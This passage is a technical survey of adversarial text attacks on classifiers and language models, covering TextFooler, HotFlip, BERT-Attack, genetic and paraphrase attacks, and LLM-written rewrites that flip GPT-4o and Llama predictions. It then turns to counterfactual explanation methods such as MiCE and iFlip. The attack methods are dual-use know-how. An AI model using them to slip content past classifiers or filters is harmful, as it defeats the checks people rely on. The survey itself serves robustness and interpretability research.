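No replacement for "ignored" changes the prediction, so TextFooler keeps the one that lowers the probability most and moves on to "cold". Two replacements for "cold" then change the prediction. "Frosty" lowers the probability more, but TextFooler picks "chilly" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, and returns "The soup was chilly and the waiter overlooked us". The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and four for the candidates that passed the filters. If TextFooler had run out of words to replace, it would have reported a failure.

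Much of the attack's effect comes from using the ranking to choose which words to change. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on single-sentence film reviews, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, it fell only to 68.3%.

The similarity filter is a weaker safeguard. Removing it lowered accuracy further, to 6.2%, and made the rewrites worse. Without the filter, "Their computer animated faces are very expressive" ended in "very diction", but even with it the sentence became "their computer animated face are very affective". It is also unclear whether the filter compares each candidate with the original text, as in the method's description, or with the partly rewritten text, as in the pseudocode. The second would let small changes add up over several replacements.

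Jin and colleagues list the typical errors of their attack. It can replace a word with a synonym for the wrong sense, as when "shows the ransom money" becomes "testify the ransom money". Some swaps also change the true label. "A kid is running" follows from a premise about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" doesn't, so a model that switches from entailment to neutral is correct.

### Using the model's gradients

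Someone with a copy of the model can avoid most of this trial and error. The soup review has 35 letters, and each could be changed to any of 25 others, which gives 875 possible single-letter changes. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of all of them at once. It is a white-box attack, meaning it uses the model's internal equations.

The classifier reads characters, and it represents each one as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1. Let J be the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. The estimated effect of the replacement is then

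change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters at that position. One forward pass through the network computes the prediction, and one backward pass computes every derivative the formula needs. Suppose that for the last letter of "cold" the derivative is −0.2 at "d", 0.5 at "k" and 0.6 at "t". Changing "d" to "t" promises the larger rise, 0.8 against 0.7. But "colt" is a real word, and HotFlip permits only changes that produce non-words, since a reader can usually see through a misspelling. It would write "colk".

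The formula is a linear approximation, so HotFlip recomputes the derivatives after each change. It uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising partial rewrites at each step, and may change up to 10% of the characters. It succeeded on 98% of texts against a classifier that sorts news into four categories. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the predicted category of a report about Soweto from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. Misspellings are so effective because a character-level model computes an embedding for any string, and the embedding of a misspelled word can be close to that of an unrelated word. Inserting an exclamation mark into "past", for example, produced an embedding closest to that of "pasturing".

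The method works poorly when it replaces whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have the same part of speech as the original and a similar embedding, as TextFooler does. They could then fool a film-review classifier on only 41 texts, 2% of those it had classified correctly, partly because they allowed only one or two replacements per text.

### Replacements from a masked language model

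TextFooler's list of synonyms for "cold" is the same whether the sentence is about soup or a reception. Masked language models such as BERT take the context into account because they are trained to fill in hidden words. In 2020, two groups used BERT to propose replacements.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, rank words much as TextFooler does, but mask each word instead of deleting it. To find replacements, they leave the whole sentence visible and take BERT's most probable words at every position. They argue that if the word were masked, BERT could suggest a fluent replacement with a different meaning, such as "cat" for "dog" in "I like the dog". Leaving the sentence visible also lets BERT produce candidates for the entire text in a single pass. For rare words, which BERT splits into pieces, they try combinations of pieces and keep those with the lowest perplexity.

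*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word it replaces and has BERT suggest alternatives. It can also insert a word beside an existing one. It filters both kinds of suggestion by sentence similarity, and replacements by part of speech as well. For example, inserting "famous" to make "The famous soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" keeps all nine original words in order, and readers would still call the sentence a complaint.

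Masked language models suggest words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad", which is grammatical but reverses the review. In the soup review, "hot" fits as naturally as "chilly", but accepting it would be a step towards the counterfactual. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms, but they acknowledge that some antonyms and irrelevant words still get through. Garg and Ramakrishnan rely on the similarity filter to catch antonyms, because "good" and "bad" are both adjectives and a part-of-speech check can't tell them apart.

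### Genetic search and whole-sentence paraphrase

A greedy search keeps one draft and never undoes a replacement. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, keep 60 drafts at a time and evolve them for up to 20 generations. To make a draft, their program picks a word at random, finds its eight nearest synonyms and keeps the four that a language model ranks as fitting best. It then inserts the one that most raises the probability of the label the attacker wants. Drafts with a higher probability of that label are more likely to become parents. Each word in a child comes from one parent or the other, so a parent with "chilly" and a parent with "overlooked" can produce a child with both. The child then receives one more random replacement.

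Breeding a population of candidate texts helped considerably. On film reviews, the full procedure succeeded for 97% of texts and changed 14.7% of the words. Making one replacement after another without a population succeeded for 52% and changed 19%. The full procedure requires a large number of queries.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, rewrite the whole sentence. They translated millions of Czech sentences into English and paired each translation with the Czech sentence's existing English version. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of both. They then trained a network on these pairs to paraphrase a sentence into a requested structure. The network turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which a sentiment classifier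 then misclassified. Turning one nine-word sentence into the other takes nine word edits, which gives a similarity of zero by edit distance, so a limit on changed words would have excluded this rewrite.

The paraphrasing network gets no feedback from the target model. It produces ten versions, and the attack counts as a success if any of them changes a correct prediction into a wrong one. The table compares the methods, using query counts for film reviews from Li and colleagues, who ran the genetic search on only 50 reviews.

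| Attack | Access needed | What it may change | What it tries to hold fixed | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | gradients | characters | 90% of the characters, no new real words | one forward and one backward pass per draft and step |
| TextFooler | label probabilities | words, to synonyms | part of speech, sentence similarity | 1,134 queries |
| BERT-Attack | label probabilities | words, to BERT's suggestions | sentence similarity, most of the words | 454 queries |
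| BAE | label probabilities | words, replaced or inserted | sentence similarity, part of speech for replacements | queries for every deletion and candidate |
| Genetic search | label probabilities | words, to synonyms | at least 75–80% of the words, fit with context | 6,493 queries |
| Paraphrase | predicted labels | the whole sentence | some shared wording, similarity of meaning | 10 rewrites to test |

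These counts don't isolate the search method, because the attacks also differ in their transformations and constraints.

### Targets, and how close is close enough

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. If a classifier gives the soup review one star out of five, changing the rating to two stars is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack aiming for five stars must get exactly five. In symbols, the untargeted goal is f(x') ≠ f(x) and the targeted goal is f(x') = t, where t is the target label. When there are only two labels, the goals are the same.

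The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks matters for natural language inference, which has three labels. Alzantot and colleagues tried to turn entailment into contradiction and the reverse, so a change to neutral didn't count. They succeeded for 70% of pairs. Morris and colleagues list the same attack as untargeted, and their version is easier because a change to neutral counts. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against BERT on inference tasks, also accepts any incorrect label. Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks therefore aren't comparable, even when the transformation and search are identical.

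Neither goal requires the closest rewrite. One misclassified paraphrase is enough to show that the model is wrong about a text it should get right, and looking for a closer one would only take more queries. So TextFooler stops at its first success and never checks whether an earlier replacement is still necessary. HotFlip can go well past the decision boundary. When Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors that the classifier made with at least 90% confidence, HotFlip still succeeded for more than 90% of texts.

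Some attacks also try to keep the text close to the original. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) targets models that return only a label, so it has no probabilities to guide its search. It substitutes random synonyms at up to 30% of positions until the prediction is wrong, then restores original words as long as the prediction stays wrong. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to look for misclassified texts that are as similar to the original as possible. These attacks are more like a search for a counterfactual, but neither is guaranteed to find the closest rewrite that changes the prediction.

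A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model is robust, since a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is stronger evidence. *S-GBT* (2026) defines one as a guarantee that f(x') = f(x) for every x' in S(x). To certify the soup review, a program could test all 256 versions. Longer texts can have too many versions to test, so the program has to prove a bound on how far synonyms can move the model's output. The guarantee still covers only the texts in S(x).

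### The first results

Between 2017 and 2020, these attacks easily fooled accurate classifiers of several designs. The table gives results from the original studies, including each study's own check on whether readers still agreed with the label.

| Attack | Target model and texts | Result | Readers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | character-level network, news | 98% success | median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7% |
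| Genetic search | LSTM (a recurrent network), film reviews | 97% success | 92.3% matched the original label |
| Paraphrase | LSTM, film-review sentences | 42% of texts broken | 77% of attacks valid |
| TextFooler | BERT, film reviews | accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% | 92% agreement, on shorter reviews and an LSTM |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, film reviews | accuracy fell from 90.9% to 11.4% | accuracy fell from 91% to 85% |
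| BAE, replacing and inserting | BERT, film reviews | accuracy fell from 85.0% to 16.0% | accuracy of 79–84%, against 90–96% on originals, over three datasets |

The rows can't be used to rank the attacks. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler against their own BERT classifier on the same kind of film review, accuracy fell to 32%, not 13.6%. The genetic search succeeded on 97% of reviews against an LSTM, but when Li and colleagues tested it against BERT, the model's accuracy was still 45.7%.

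The two BERT-based attacks also give conflicting evidence on whether BERT's suggestions work better than a list of synonyms. BERT-Attack did slightly better than TextFooler against BERT on these reviews, but BAE did worse than TextFooler when it could only replace words, leaving BERT's accuracy at 46%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT's suggestions cannot fool a classifier built from the same network. BERT-Attack's success counts against that explanation, and differences in filtering are at least as plausible.

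Rewriting reduced readers' accuracy more on inference tasks than on film reviews. On sentence pairs rewritten by BERT-Attack, it fell from 90% to 70%, so some of the model's apparent errors may be cases where the rewrite had changed the correct answer. Later work found that many attacks of this period failed under tighter constraints.

### Language models as classifiers

All of those targets were small networks trained for a single task. A large language model can classify texts from an instruction alone, and it may return only a word, without the probabilities that TextFooler's ranking step needs. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instead prompts the model for its confidence and uses the answer to guide synonym swaps. The attack succeeded more often when it could replace more words and try more synonyms, and the increase was steepest on the longest texts. In one case, two substitutions changed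 a model's answer from positive to negative. *CluCERT* (2025) uses an example of the same weakness, involving a single synonym swap, to motivate certifying language models. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

An attacker who can't query the target may attack a stand-in model and hope that the rewrites also fool the target. Such transfer was unreliable even between older classifiers. Jin and colleagues found that BERT still correctly classified 90% of the film reviews that had fooled a simpler network, and 68% of the inference pairs. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports success rates close to 100% for its transfer attack on film reviews when the target is BERT or one of two smaller networks. It also reports gains over other methods against Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5, but at least one of those methods was weak, with success rates of 18.8% and 12.2% against Llama.

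Language models can also write the attacks. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, found that rewrites generated by language models changed 25–97% of GPT-4o's correct predictions and 60–100% of Llama-3-70B's, depending on the task and which of two methods produced the rewrites. An earlier method based on typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrase changed at most 1.15%. So these models were robust to the simpler edits but not to paraphrase in general. Both models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

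The higher rates also depend on who or what judges whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Sultana and colleagues used a language model for this. When they checked one method's output by hand, they found that Llama had given high similarity scores to rewrites containing only fragments of the original. Some of the successes against Llama may therefore not be adversarial examples.

The true label is easier to preserve when the task is to classify statements as truthful or made up. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three language models paraphrased both kinds of statement so that a trained classifier would mistake one for the other. Before each new attempt, the language model received its previous attempts with the classifier's verdict and confidence. Whether an event happened doesn't depend on how it is described,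 so a paraphrase keeps the true label as long as it keeps the claims. Someone still has to check that the claims are unchanged, and no human filtered the output in this study.

The older attacks are still used alongside the new ones. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify linked documents, mainly uses text generated by language models, but adds TextFooler, BAE, HotFlip and a thesaurus-based attack because the generated text may be too noticeable. Small classifiers are also still in use, and *Q-FAKER* (2025) justifies attacking them by their accuracy and low cost. On 1,000 texts from one dataset, a fine-tuned BERT scored 98.4%, compared with 98.1% for LLaMA-7B and 95.6% for Mistral-7B working from instructions alone.

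## Producing a counterfactual explanation

An attack succeeds once the target model makes a mistake. A counterfactual explanation must also help someone understand why the model made its original prediction, so it matters which words the rewrite changes.

### What the reader should learn

Philosophers and psychologists have found that people tend to explain an event by contrasting it with something that could have happened instead. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) apply this to language models in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*. In one of their examples, the question is "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" and the answer is "the drawer". The answer isn't "on the bed" because the question includes the word "not", without which the bed would be the better answer. It isn't "in the laundry hamper" because the question says "clean" instead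 of "dirty". Methods that only highlight influential words don't specify an alternative, so a reader can't tell from them what would have produced a particular other label.

A rewrite should therefore show which features of the text would have had to differ for the model to give the other label. The rewrite must receive that label (validity), or the explanation is false. It should change as little as possible (minimality), since needlessly changing "waiter" to "waitress" would make that change look like part of the reason. It should also read like ordinary text (fluency), because models behave unpredictably on garbled input and the garbling alone may change the prediction. The survey by Wang and colleagues adds diversity, meaning several different rewrites of the same text, since each rewrite shows only one way to reach the other label. For example, the soup review might also have been labeled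 positive if the soup had stayed cold but the waiter had enchanted us.

These requirements conflict. Rewriting much of the text is more likely to change the prediction, but readers then can't tell which change was responsible. Deleting the decisive words keeps the edit small but leaves a broken sentence.

### MiCE, step by step

MiCE, a method by Ross and colleagues, uses two models. The target model stays unchanged, and the editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text.

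In the first stage, the program trains the editor to fill in missing words. It takes reviews from the training data, hides between 20% and 55% of the words in each and puts the label in front. For the soup review, the editor might receive "negative: The soup was ___ and the waiter ___ us" and have to supply "cold" and "ignored". Over thousands of reviews, it learns which words go with which label in a given context.

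The program chooses the words to hide by their influence on the target model. For each word i, it computes how the model's score s for the label responds to small shifts in the word's embedding, and adds up the absolute values:

importance of word i = Σⱼ |∂s/∂eᵢⱼ|

Here eᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the embedding of word i. If an embedding had three numbers, with derivatives of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, the word's importance would be 0.8. The program hides the words with the highest importance.

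To produce the explanation in the second stage, the program again hides the most important words, but this time it writes the other label in front, as in "positive: The soup was ___ and the waiter ___ us". The editor generates 15 ways to fill the gaps, and the target model classifies each result.

MiCE runs a binary search between 0% and 55% of the text to find out how much to hide. In a 320-word review, it would start by hiding 88 words, the midpoint. If some filling changes the prediction, it tries 44. If no filling of 44 gaps is enough, it tries 66, and if that works, 55. If none of the four attempts in a search succeeds, the program keeps the three rewrites with the highest probability of the desired label and edits them again, for up to three rounds in total. Each round after the first requires 180 candidate texts (3 rewrites × 4 attempts × 15 fillings). A film review takes about 15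 seconds on average.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on a classifier of film reviews, a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into six topics, and a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a passage. MiCE reached the desired label for 100%, 99% and 92% of texts respectively, changing an average of 17%, 26% and 33% of the words. For tasks with more than two labels, they always used the model's second choice as the target, which is probably the easiest label to reach.

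They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The results below are for film reviews.

| Version of MiCE | Flip rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 17.3% |
| Random words hidden instead of important ones | 100% | 25.7% |
| No training of the editor | 99.5% | 36.0% |
| No labels given to the editor in either stage | 99.4% | 36.9% |

The flip rate hardly differs between versions. A search that tests so many candidates nearly always finds one that changes the prediction, even with an editor that has no information about the task. The gradients and labels make the edits smaller and therefore more useful as explanations.

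Even so, 17% of a 230-word review is about 40 words, which is long for an explanation. Some of those changes may be unnecessary. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE doesn't check whether part of an edit would have been enough by itself. A program could check this afterwards by restoring the original words one at a time, as the hard-label attack does.

"Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)" compares MiCE's edits to 76 film reviews with edits people had made to the same reviews to change their true label. People changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. People were changing what the review meant, while MiCE searched for edits that would change the classifier's prediction, so the low overlap isn't necessarily a failure of MiCE.

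### Control codes, latent spaces and prompts

Another generator, Polyjuice (Wu et al., 2021), lets the user choose the kind of edit. It is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences, where each pair has a control code that names the kind of change between them. With the code "negation", it might turn the soup review into "The soup was not cold and the waiter ignored us". Polyjuice receives no target label and doesn't check whether any classifier changes its prediction. Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023) note in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box* that such tools mainly serve other purposes, such as producing extra training data.

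GYC (Generate Your Counterfactuals; Madaan and colleagues, 2021) changes a text's latent representation, the numbers that a neural network computes from the text. It keeps a language model fixed and adds a small second model that shifts these numbers until the output has the desired property. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, methods of this type can minimise distance and prediction error together, as in the shared objective for attacks and counterfactuals, so the target model can guide the search.

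Other latent-space methods are simpler to write down. If g turns a text into a point in the latent space and g⁻¹ turns a point back into text, they compute

x' = g⁻¹(g(x) + ε)

where ε is a small shift. One of them, xSPELLS, adds random noise, while another, cfGAN, uses a trained network to choose the shift. The difficulty is that a small shift in the latent space can produce a large change in the words. When Delaunay and colleagues gave cfGAN the sentence "This is one of Polanski's best films", it returned "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all". Growing Language, a method of their own that replaces individual words, returned "This is one of Polanski's worst films".

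The easiest approach is to ask a large language model to write one. FIZLE, from Bhattacharjee and colleagues in 2024, has two versions. The naive version prompts the model for a minimally edited text that would receive the other label. The guided version prompts it first to list the words that determined the label, and then to change as few of them as possible.

### Explaining the task instead of the model

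Prompts like these contain the text and a label, but nothing about how the target model works. Suppose the soup review ends with a score: "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us. 2/10". One classifier uses only the words and another uses only the number, and both predict negative. A language model asked for a positive version might write "The soup was hot and the waiter welcomed us. 9/10". It would write the same for either classifier, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes them.

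Both classifiers then predict positive, so the rewrite is valid for both, but it is a misleading explanation of the classifier that uses only the number. The closest rewrite for that classifier would change only "2/10" to "9/10". A reader who sees the longer rewrite will think that the soup and the waiter influenced the prediction. The language model's changes reflect what makes a review positive in general rather than what this classifier uses.

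The target model has to influence which words change, through its gradients, its probabilities or repeated queries. Testing finished rewrites on the model and discarding the failures isn't enough, because a misleading rewrite can pass. Polyjuice can edit words selected using LIME or SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction. MiCE uses the target model's gradients and the results of testing its candidate rewrites on that model.

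### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five generators on BERT. They used 1,000 texts each from SST-2, which contains single sentences from film reviews, and QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. They repurposed HotFlip, an attack, as an explainer, and their version replaces words or pieces of words instead of single letters. CLOSS takes plausible substitutes from a masked language model, uses gradients to find promising ones, and estimates what each adds when combined with others. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the FIZLE rewrites.

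| Method | SST-2: flip rate | SST-2: edit similarity | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: edit similarity | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

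The prompted rewrites were more fluent than those of the two gradient-based methods. They usually changed the prediction on film reviews but mostly failed to on QNLI. GPT-4 and BERT are both likely to treat words that express sentiment as important, but it is harder to guess which words BERT uses to match a question with an answer. McAleese and Keane suggest that it may be impossible to identify those words reliably without the classifier's gradients.

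The guided version of FIZLE did worse than the naive one on both datasets. One possible reason is that GPT-4's list of decisive words often differed from BERT's. Another is that the guided version made smaller edits, which are less likely to succeed. Gradients alone are not sufficient either, since HotFlip uses them but changed fewer predictions on film reviews than either FIZLE prompt did.

Delaunay and colleagues asked whether latent spaces are worth their complexity. They tested six methods on fake headlines, spam messages and film-review sentences, using 100 texts for each task and classifier. They developed two of the methods themselves, Growing Net and Growing Language. Growing Net takes related words, including antonyms, from the thesaurus WordNet. It makes 2,000 copies of the text and replaces one random word in each, then two, and so on until a prediction changes. Growing Language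 does much the same with words that have similar embeddings. The oldest method, SEDC, is Martens and Provost's technique of removing influential words. The table shows flip rates for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The study also covered a random forest and a simple neural network.

| Method | Where the change takes place | Headlines | Spam | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | words, by removal | 100% | 56% | 98% |
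| Growing Net | words, from a thesaurus | 88% | 84% | 90% |
| Growing Language | words, from embeddings | 77% | 17% | 92% |
| Polyjuice | latent space, with control codes | 21% | 16% | 29% |
| xSPELLS | latent space, with noise | 77% | 91% | 91% |
| cfGAN | latent space, with a trained network | 9% | 3% | 48% |

They conclude that the opaque methods bring no significant gain in performance. The evidence is strong for cfGAN and weaker for xSPELLS, which had the highest flip rate on spam. But xSPELLS also made the largest changes to the text, so its rewrites are poor explanations even when they are valid.

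Polyjuice had low flip rates in both studies, as expected for a tool that doesn't aim at a particular prediction. Their fluency results conflict. Polyjuice had the lowest perplexity on film reviews in McAleese and Keane's comparison, but Delaunay and colleagues rank it among the least plausible methods. The two studies used different texts and scored them with different language models. Delaunay and colleagues also rank cfGAN as the most plausible method, despite its sentence about "shot kingdom intelligence", so these rankings deserve little weight.

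Neither study included MiCE. Delaunay and colleagues left it out because of its computing cost.

### Asking again until the prediction changes

A prompted language model can get information about the target model if a program reports each failure and asks for another attempt. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, call their version of this loop iFlip. The language model rewrites the text and the target model classifies the result. If the result gets the desired label, the loop stops. Otherwise the language model revises its last attempt using feedback, up to a fixed number of times. The feedback can be the target model's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced its prediction, or the language model's written comments on its own attempt.

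When Llama 3.3 70B rewrote texts to change BERT's predictions of news topics, the naive version of FIZLE changed 42% of the predictions and iFlip with written comments changed 90%. The similarity score between originals and rewrites was 0.71 for FIZLE and 0.53 for iFlip, so iFlip also changed the meaning more.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus got their most informative results by varying the feedback in an experiment with a smaller writing model, OLMo2-7B. The table shows flip rates, with FIZLE's single attempt for comparison. In the inference task, the program edits either the premise or the hypothesis.

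| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Premise edited | Hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one attempt | 59% | 31% | 31% | 40% |
| iFlip, none | 96% | 74% | 51% | 78% |
| iFlip, random words | 97% | 79% | 67% | 76% |
| iFlip, influential words (SHAP) | 97% | 80% | 59% | 76% |
| iFlip, confidence | 96% | 78% | 66% | 83% |
| iFlip, written comments | 98% | 74% | 64% | 77% |

Most of the improvement over FIZLE appears even without feedback, and seems to come mainly from trying repeatedly and stopping at the first success. Revisions made after a success sometimes undo it. Pointing to randomly chosen words worked about as well as pointing to influential ones, and better when the program edited premises. Wang, Wang and Feldhus suggest that language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing only the words listed.

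Pointing to the most influential words instead of the least influential ones reduced the amount of editing by 11% and raised the flip rate by about 1%. The loop largely solves the problem of validity on film reviews, but it never reduces the edits in a successful rewrite, so some of the changes may have had no effect on the prediction.

Three people also rated their satisfaction with rewrites of ten news texts on a six-point scale. The average was 5.1 for iFlip and 2.9 for FIZLE. The sample is very small, and the ratings don't show whether anyone understood the classifier better.

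### Models that explain their own predictions

A language model that classifies a text can also write the counterfactual. This might give it an advantage, since its own prediction is the one that has to change. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, was asked for a minimal edit that would change the label, and then classified the edited text. The tasks were sentiment classification of film reviews and a two-label version of natural language inference.

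Larger models did much better. Averaged over three ways of prompting, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. On inference, the rate rose from 20% to 89% for Llama and from 51% to 94% for Qwen. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Both families date from 2024, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues in today's strongest models.

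Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether the edits fall on evidence that people consider relevant. Their datasets include passages that human annotators marked as reasons for the label, and the measure is

ESMP = edits inside marked passages / all edits

The name stands for evidence-supported modification precision. If annotators marked "cold" and "ignored us" in the soup review, and a model changed "cold", "ignored" and "waiter", its score would be 2/3. On film reviews, the average score rose from 0.33 for the smallest Llama model to 0.50 for the largest, and from 0.30 to 0.59 for Qwen. Even the largest models therefore made 40% to 50% of their edits outside the marked passages.

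One of the prompts asked the model to list the decisive words before editing, much like guided FIZLE. Of the three prompts, it gave the highest ESMP in 15 of 20 settings and the rewrites closest to the original in 15 of 20. Kalyvas and colleagues say that it also lowered the flip rate, but their detailed results show a higher flip rate than with the plain prompt in 11 settings and a lower one in nine. The flip rate fell on both tasks for the two largest Qwen models, so a list that looks sensible to people may not contain what those models need to change.

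The flip rate, the share of edits that change a model's prediction, has been called "faithfulness", but a high flip rate is weak evidence that a model can identify the reasons for its own prediction. Replacing a negative restaurant review with "The soup was magnificent and the waiter treated us like royalty" would change the prediction of almost any sentiment classifier, so a model can write that sentence without any information about where its own prediction would change. To show that it has this information, the model would have to find a small edit that is just enough to change its prediction.

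*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that models struggle to produce counterfactual explanations that are both valid and minimal. By default, their counterfactuals are valid but too trivial to reveal much about the decision. Mayne and colleagues think a model needs to predict how it would classify the edited text before offering it as an explanation. The models didn't do this unprompted, and explicitly telling them to did not significantly improve the results. The paper leaves open whether this limitation is fundamental.

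The two studies are compatible. Kalyvas and colleagues found that the rewrites stayed fairly close to the originals, but they explicitly don't claim that no closer rewrite would have worked. So a large model can have a high flip rate while making larger edits than necessary.

### Whether readers can predict the model

If an explanation has taught someone how a model works, that person should be better at predicting what the model will do with a new text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 people. Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

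Participants' accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. There were 100 questions for each of seven kinds of alteration, so the gain was 14 more correct answers out of 700. Accuracy rose by six points when the altered question added supporting facts, but fell by two when GPT-3.5 had written it. Some plausible explanations led participants away from correct predictions. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant wrongly took this as a clue to how GPT-4 would answer about police officers.

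Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict what a model will do, but their human results support a small benefit at most. People's confidence rose much more, which is a reason for caution. The gains were larger when other language models made the predictions, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions people had answered, the language model matched the human participant's prediction only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for human readers.

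The explanations in this study were step-by-step reasoning and justifications written after the answer, and counterfactuals served only as test questions. The same design would work for counterfactual explanations. Researchers could show people the soup review with "hot" and "welcomed", then ask them what the classifier will predict if the soup is hot but the waiter still ignores us.

### When an irrelevant word changes the prediction

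A rewrite can be valid, minimal and fluent and still look like a bad explanation. MiCE changed the prediction for one enthusiastic film review from positive to negative by replacing the final score of 7/10 with 4/10, and left the praise for the acting and characters in place. A reader might object that this explains nothing, because such a review isn't positive because of its score. The objection is stronger if changing "waiter" to "waitress" alters the prediction, since the gender of the staff has nothing to do with sentiment.

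The reply, as with "chilly", is that the edit faithfully shows a defect in the classifier. Ross and colleagues used the 7/10 example as a clue to a wider fault. They took 902 reviews in which MiCE had changed no more than 5% of the text, and compared how often it removed each word with how often that word occurred:

ratio for a word = its share of all removals / its share of all words

A word that makes up 0.1% of the text but 2% of removals has a ratio of 20. When MiCE edited reviews to get a negative prediction, the three items with the highest ratios were 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10. When it edited them to get a positive prediction, 4/10 had the highest ratio. Ross and colleagues infer that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review that contains a score. A developer could respond by, for example, removing scores from the training data.

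A single edit is much weaker evidence than this pattern. Suppose a classifier gives the soup review a 51% probability of being negative, and "waitress" lowers it to 49%. The prediction changes, but the word has only a slight influence, and almost any other edit that lowered the probability would have changed the prediction too. If the probability falls from 95% to 10%, the word matters a great deal, at least in this review. An explanation should give the probabilities before and after the edit, and anyone who suspects a general fault should try the same replacement in other texts.

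The objection does hold for garbled rewrites. If the prediction changes when "Polanski's best films" becomes "shot kingdom intelligence' s all", the classifier may well have a fault, but the reader can't tell which feature of the original sentence mattered.

How researchers score explanations affects whether they find such faults. Annotators asked to mark the reasons for a negative label would be unlikely to mark the word "waiter", so a rewrite that changes only that word to "waitress" would have an ESMP of zero. Yet developers most need to see this rewrite if it changes the prediction substantially.

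## Producing a style transfer

Unlike a counterfactual explanation, a style transfer may replace every word as long as the content stays the same, so researchers first have to decide what counts as content. They disagree about this, and the definition they choose determines whether turning a negative review into a positive one is a style transfer.

### Whether sentiment is a style

*A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (Toshevska and Gievska, 2021) requires the new sentence to keep the meaning of the old one. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) has a stricter requirement. It defines style as common patterns in the choice of words and grammatical constructions, as distinct from content, so the output must be a paraphrase of the input. The formal soup review meets this requirement, but "The soup was hot and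 the waiter welcomed us" does not. The paper calls changes like the second one attribute transfer, and it leaves sentiment, gender and political slant out of its experiments.

The looser definition is based on data. According to the review *Text Style Transfer*, researchers in the field usually treat a style as a label that separates one collection of texts from another. The review calls it arguable whether sentiment is a style, but includes it because most existing methods work on any labelled collection. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, also adopt a data-driven definition, while noting that a linguist would not count sentiment as style. This definition can also cover tasks very different from changing sentiment. Shen and colleagues used their style transfer method for sentiment, but also to decode a cipher that replaces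 words with other symbols and to restore the order of shuffled sentences.

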